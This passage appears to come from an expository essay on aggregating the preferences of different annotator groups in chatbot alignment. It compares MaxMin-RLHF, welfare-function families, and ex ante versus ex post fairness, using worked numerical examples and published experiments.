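Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r_g is the reward model for group g. E averages over prompts and the answers the model might give. The last term penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model to raise that reward.

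Datasets rarely record which group an annotator belongs to, so the method sorts annotators by their choices. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The developer then assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts their comparisons, retrains each reward model on its group's comparisons, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In a test with 60 annotators simulated by GPT-4, 30 from each of two groups with different tastes, the procedure sorted everyone correctly after four rounds, though real annotators may not fall into such distinct groups.

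Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a single reward model on pooled data. When the two groups were equally large, it predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy rose to 72 per cent for the majority and fell to 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

They then trained a chatbot with each method. GPT-4 judged, by each group's standards, how often the chatbot's answers to 50 prompts beat the original model's. The table gives these win rates in per cent for three pairs of groups.

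| Pair | Group | MaxMin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| 1 | Second | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| 2 | First | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| 2 | Second | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| 3 | First | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| 3 | Second | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

Compared with the single reward model trained on ten-to-one data, MaxMin raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. A win rate from 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of these gaps is conclusive alone, but all three are in the same direction. The majority may not have lost anything because the groups' tastes were compatible. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. If the only options were One-sided and Reversed, group B could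 gain only if group A lost.

Like any maximin rule, the method ignores group size, so a developer who allows for one more group may create a tiny worst-off group that then determines the direction of training.

### From the sum to the minimum

Many rules lie between the sum and the minimum. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use a family that we can write with Atkinson's parameter θ:

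W = (average of v_g^(1−θ))^(1/(1−θ))

Here v_g is group g's average reward, and W is Atkinson's equal amount, applied to groups. As before, W gives the same ranking as the average when θ is 0 and the same ranking as the product as θ approaches 1, then moves towards the ranking given by the minimum as θ rises further. For One-sided, W is 5 when θ is 0, approaches 3 as θ approaches 1, and is 1.8 when θ is 2, while for Compromise it is 4.5 for every θ.

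Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose a different family:

W = (1/α) log(average of e^(αr_g))

With α = −1/b, this is the formula Hahami and colleagues used to mark down uncertain rewards. It again gives a value close to the average when α is near 0 and close to the minimum when α is very negative. One-sided falls below Compromise when α is less than about −0.06. Hahami and colleagues applied the formula to several guesses about one standard, whereas here it applies to groups with different standards.

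Zhong and colleagues' algorithm applies the two kinds of caution separately. It finds the reward functions compatible with each group's comparisons, then scores a system by the product of the groups' average rewards under the least favourable of those functions. More data would reduce the caution about what each group wants, but the product would still favour an even distribution between groups.

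Multiplying every group's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the first family's rankings, and adding the same number to every group's rewards doesn't change the second family's. The first family needs positive rewards, so Zhong and colleagues add a constant C to all of them. C cannot be inferred from the annotators' choices, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it can change which system is best. In the running example, the product for Compromise is (4.5 + C)² and the product for One-sided is (9 + C)(1 + C), so Compromise wins when C is below 11.25 and One-sided wins when it is above.

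### Who counts as worst off

Maximin also requires comparing one group's rewards with another's, but the groups' reward models may not share a scale. Suppose we set the reward for the original chatbot's answer at 0 for both groups. Group A prefers a new answer to it 90 per cent of the time, and group B does so 60 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the new answer a reward of 2.2 for A and 0.41 for B, so B appears to be worse off.

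But B's annotators may care just as much as A's and choose less consistently, perhaps because they were tired or the question was hard to judge. If we multiply B's rewards by six to correct for this, the answer is worth 2.4 to B, and A becomes the worst-off group. Setting B's zero at an answer that B likes 2 points less than the original one would also put B ahead of A.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) instead compares each group's welfare with what the group would get from its own best feasible lottery over answers. This removes the need for a common unit, but it can change who counts as worst off. Suppose A has 4.5 out of a possible 9, and B has 2 out of a possible 3. A counts as worse off because it has half of its possible welfare while B has two thirds, even though B has less in total. A group whose needs are hard to meet then looks well served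 because the system could do little more for it.

Group Robust Preference Optimization, a 2024 method that the same paper discusses, minimises the largest training loss of any group. The loss measures how badly the system fits a group's recorded choices. This method avoids comparing welfare, but a group can have a large loss just because its members answer inconsistently.

### When the choice of rule makes little difference

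In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in Britain for their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model wrote 16 statements that a group might agree on, and a reward model predicted how far each member would agree with each statement. A welfare function then used these predictions to select one statement. Participants preferred statements from the best system to the best human-written opinions more than 65 per cent of the time.

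In a further experiment, the researchers selected one statement by the average predicted agreement, one by the product and one by the minimum, and participants then rated all three. The researchers expected each statement to do best on the measure used to select it, but none did so reliably. The only clear difference was that the statement selected by the average had a higher minimum rating than the one selected by the minimum, the opposite of what they expected.

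Bakker and colleagues suggest that maximising average agreement already raises the lowest ratings most, so the three rules produce similar results. People who already agree strongly can't rate much higher on a seven-point scale. Prediction errors may also have contributed. The minimum depends on one person's predicted rating, so a single error can change the choice, while errors partly cancel in an average. The groups were also fairly united. In one of the main evaluations, everyone who took a side took the same side in about half the cases.

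*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) estimates how often the sum and the product select different options. They did so in 17 per cent of randomly generated choices between three proposals affecting three groups. The figure was 15 per cent for cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a system that lists the values for and against an action, but only 0.7 per cent for cases from the Moral Machine, a survey about accidents with driverless cars. Moore and colleagues consider these figures rough because they depend on how one turns each dataset into utilities.

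### Whether people favour the sum or the product

Moore and colleagues also asked American adults to judge cases in which the two rules disagree. Participants imagined a health department choosing between three proposals for three equally large groups, and picked the "best compromise". In one case, the proposals reduced the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts.

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
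|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

When participants saw only numbers, 54 per cent of their answers matched the product and 17 per cent matched the sum. When they also saw a bar chart whose total area represented the sum, 76 per cent matched the product and 12 per cent the sum, even though the chart should have made the option with the largest sum more attractive. Participants also favoured the product over the minimum, and over a sum with a penalty for inequality, when those rules disagreed with it.

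The participants belonged to none of the groups, so fear of losing out cannot explain their answers. But they were asked for a compromise, which may have steered them toward an option that everyone could accept. The amounts were also in dollars, days, minutes or years rather than utilities, so someone who thinks the first $50 matters most can choose Proposal Three and still agree with Harsanyi.

Which proposal has the larger product again depends on the zero point. If an unrelated reform were about to save every group another $50, multiplying the groups' total savings would favour Proposal Two, by 1,162,851 to 1,030,301.

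### Averaging over prompts before comparing groups

MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over prompts and sampled answers before it takes the minimum. It is therefore an ex ante rule, and like other ex ante rules, it can treat a lottery between unequal results as fair. A group's gains on one prompt can also offset its losses on another.

Suppose users ask two prompts equally often. The chatbot can answer the first with One-sided or Compromise and the second with Reversed or Compromise.

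| Policy | First prompt: A, B | Second prompt: A, B | Average for A, B | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | 9, 1 | 1, 9 | 5, 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Compromise | 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If we ignore the drift penalty, MaxMin-RLHF favours taking turns because this gives the worst-off group an average of 5 instead of 4.5. Taking the minimum for each prompt before averaging would favour Compromise. The same conflict arises with a single prompt if the chatbot can answer it with One-sided half the time and Reversed the other half.

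The gain on the second prompt makes up for the loss on the first only for members of B who ask both. If each member asks both prompts equally often, each averages 5. But if half ask only the first prompt and the rest ask only the second, the first half always get 1 and the rest always get 9. The group's average is 5 in both cases, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them.

Park, Liu and colleagues apply their formula to each answer before averaging, so their rule is ex post. If α is below about −0.06, the chatbot therefore gives Compromise both times. In their study of when an assistant should ask a question, Park, Donahue and Raghavan also measure welfare over the answers that users actually receive. But a rule applied to one answer at a time cannot give extra weight to a group that has already lost on many other answers.

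Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, do take each group's record into account. They trained small language models to predict how people in different countries or demographic groups answer survey questions, with a separate reward for matching each group's answers. The training algorithm keeps a running average of each group's rewards and gives more weight to groups that have fallen behind. If two groups average 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Compared with plain averaging, this weighting improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28 per cent. In most tests, it also gave a higher overall average than training for the minimum.

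APPA combines two different ideas of fairness. Its weights depend on how groups have fared over many questions, but its fairness index measures how equal their rewards are on each question and then averages the results. A model that alternates between One-sided and Reversed scores 0.61 on this index, while one that always gives Compromise scores 1, although both treat the groups equally overall. The tests also used another model's predictions of each group's answers as targets, so matching a wrong prediction would look like success.

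### Expected welfare or the welfare of expectations

Researchers in reinforcement learning disagree more openly about the order of averaging. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) compare two policies. The first, a version of Diamond's coin toss, gives two users rewards of (1, 0) or (0, 1) at even odds. The second gives each user slightly less than ½ for certain. The geometric mean of the users' expected rewards is slightly higher under the first policy, at ½, but the geometric mean of their actual rewards under that policy is always 0. Fan and colleagues therefore maximise expected welfare and choose the second policy.

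They still allow users to take turns within an episode (one complete run of a task). For example, an assistant that buys desserts for a household should remember who got their favourite last week. The objective adds up each person's rewards over the episode, applies the welfare function to the totals, and then averages the result over chance. This makes training harder. Fan and colleagues prove that, for the geometric mean, no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best policy in every case unless P equals NP. If the welfare function is instead applied to each person's expected rewards, an efficient method exists for tasks with a manageable number of states.

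Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, reject this order. They adjust an already trained system to serve several parties more fairly, using a welfare function that gives more weight to whoever has less. They argue that because this function is nonlinear, maximising expected welfare cannot ensure fairness, and that a designer must instead maximise the welfare of expected returns. With weights of ¾ for the worse-off user and ¼ for the other, Fan and colleagues' lottery scores ½ by this method and ¼ by expected welfare.

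Nonlinearity explains why the two methods give different scores, but it is no reason to prefer either. Siddique and colleagues protect each party's expected total reward, while Fan and colleagues protect the parties in each run. Siddique and colleagues' method also bases its actions on the rewards each party has already received during the episode. Their stated objective does not require this memory, because a randomised policy can achieve the same expected totals without it. Expected welfare does require it, because a fair result in a run depends on what has already happened in that run.

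*FairDICE* (2025), which learns from recorded data, also maximises the welfare of expected returns. The methods differ in which later gains can make up for a loss.

| Method | What the welfare function applies to | What can offset a party's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Park, Liu and colleagues | Each answer | Nothing outside that answer |
| Fan and colleagues | Totals for each episode | Gains in the same episode |
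| MaxMin-RLHF, Zhong and colleagues | Averages over prompts and answers | Gains on other prompts or from other random answers |
| Siddique and colleagues, *FairDICE* | Expected totals | Gains in other possible runs |

### What each order makes possible

The order also affects what a system can guarantee. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studies where to build a facility when everyone wants it close to home and may lie about where they live. Suppose two people live at −1 and 1 on a line. Building at the midpoint puts each of them 1 unit away. But if the person at 1 claims to live at 3, the midpoint moves to 1, where she lives.

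The planner can instead toss a coin and build at one of the two reported locations. If both people are honest, each has an expected distance of 1. If the person at 1 claims to live at 3, her expected distance rises to 2, so she has no reason to lie. The largest expected distance is 1, the same as with an honest midpoint, but the expected largest distance rises from 1 to 2 because one person always lives 2 units from the chosen site.

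For any number of people on a line, a method that gives nobody a reason to lie can match the ideal by the ex ante measure. By the ex post measure, the best such method is 1.5 times as bad as the ideal in the worst case. In two dimensions, Barak and Talgam-Cohen found a method that is at most 1.598 times as bad as the ideal ex ante, and proved that no such method can guarantee a ratio below about 1.605 ex post. As the number of dimensions grows, the best guarantee for both measures approaches 2, which is no better than always building at one particular person's home. Preferences about chatbot answers probably vary along many more than two dimensions, so lotteries may offer little protection against false reports there.

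*Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) compares the two orders for a planner who divides a fixed budget among n people arriving one at a time. She learns how much each person would benefit only when they arrive, and must set their share before the next person comes. If she knows the probabilities, the ex ante order guarantees her half the welfare she could achieve if she knew every benefit in advance, whatever the value of θ. With the ex post order and θ above 1, she can guarantee only 1/n of that welfare, or a twentieth for 20 people, which is the same guarantee she would get by dividing the budget equally regardless of what she learns.

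The ex ante guarantee depends on her knowing the probabilities. If she has only past samples and θ is above 1, the guarantee also falls to 1/n, because no fixed number of samples is enough to reliably identify who will need most of the budget. A chatbot developer who trains for the minimum may have the same problem with a group whose urgent needs rarely appear in the data.

### Small repeated stakes and single large ones

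Averaging first suits an assistant whose errors are small and whose users come back often. Suppose an assistant repeatedly chooses at random between One-sided and Reversed for the same person. As in Zhao's series of rescues, after five independent choices that person has only an even chance of having done better than with Compromise, but after many she very probably will have. An assistant that picks music for a household could reasonably work this way.

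This reasoning fails if the same person keeps losing. An assistant might consistently favour A on the questions that one member of B asks most often, and more questions would only add to her losses. The developer therefore has to track individual users, or at least groups whose members ask similar things.

The developer must also decide how far back to count rewards when judging who is worse off. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who repeatedly share a cake and a doughnut. Each values the doughnut at 0.5, but Alice values the cake at 0.2 and Bob at 0.3. If the system maximises the lower reward in each round, Alice gets the doughnut every time, and after ten rounds she has 5 and Bob has 3. Counting all past rewards corrects this. But if Alice has used the system alone for a long time before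 Bob arrives, the system may give him almost everything until he catches up.

Kumar and Yeoh instead reduce the weight of past rewards, for instance by 10 per cent each round. The weighted total can then never exceed ten times the largest reward from one round, which keeps the learning problem manageable. People also tend to care less about old inequalities, but that doesn't settle whether an assistant should. Giving less weight to the past seems harmless when dividing desserts, but not when someone is still affected by a serious loss.

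Large one-off decisions usually call for the ex post order, because the person who loses may have no later chance to recover. In the college chatbot example, the grant information was worth 9 to low-income students and 4 to high-income students, and the other advice was worth 1 and 5. If each student asks only once and the chatbot gives the grant information with probability p, the two groups' averages are 1 + 8p and 5 − p. The lower average is highest when the two are equal, at p = 4/9. MaxMin training without a drift penalty would therefore aim for an average of 4.56 in both groups, and five out of nine low-income students would not hear about the grant. If training used the minimum for each answer, or the plain average, the chatbot would give the grant information every time.

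Where maximising the average would sacrifice a small group, a developer could add a minimum standard. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, with maximin as a special case. For decisions like the student's, the limit has to apply to the result she actually gets. If it applies only to her expected result, a lottery that usually leaves her uninformed can still satisfy it.

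Sometimes each person's chances matter even in a large decision. An assistant allocating one medical appointment between two equally needy patients faces Diamond's choice, and only the ex ante order can favour a fair draw. The grant information is different because the chatbot can give it to every student who needs it. The chatbot could also ask about family income first, then give low-income students advice worth 9 and high-income students advice worth 5.
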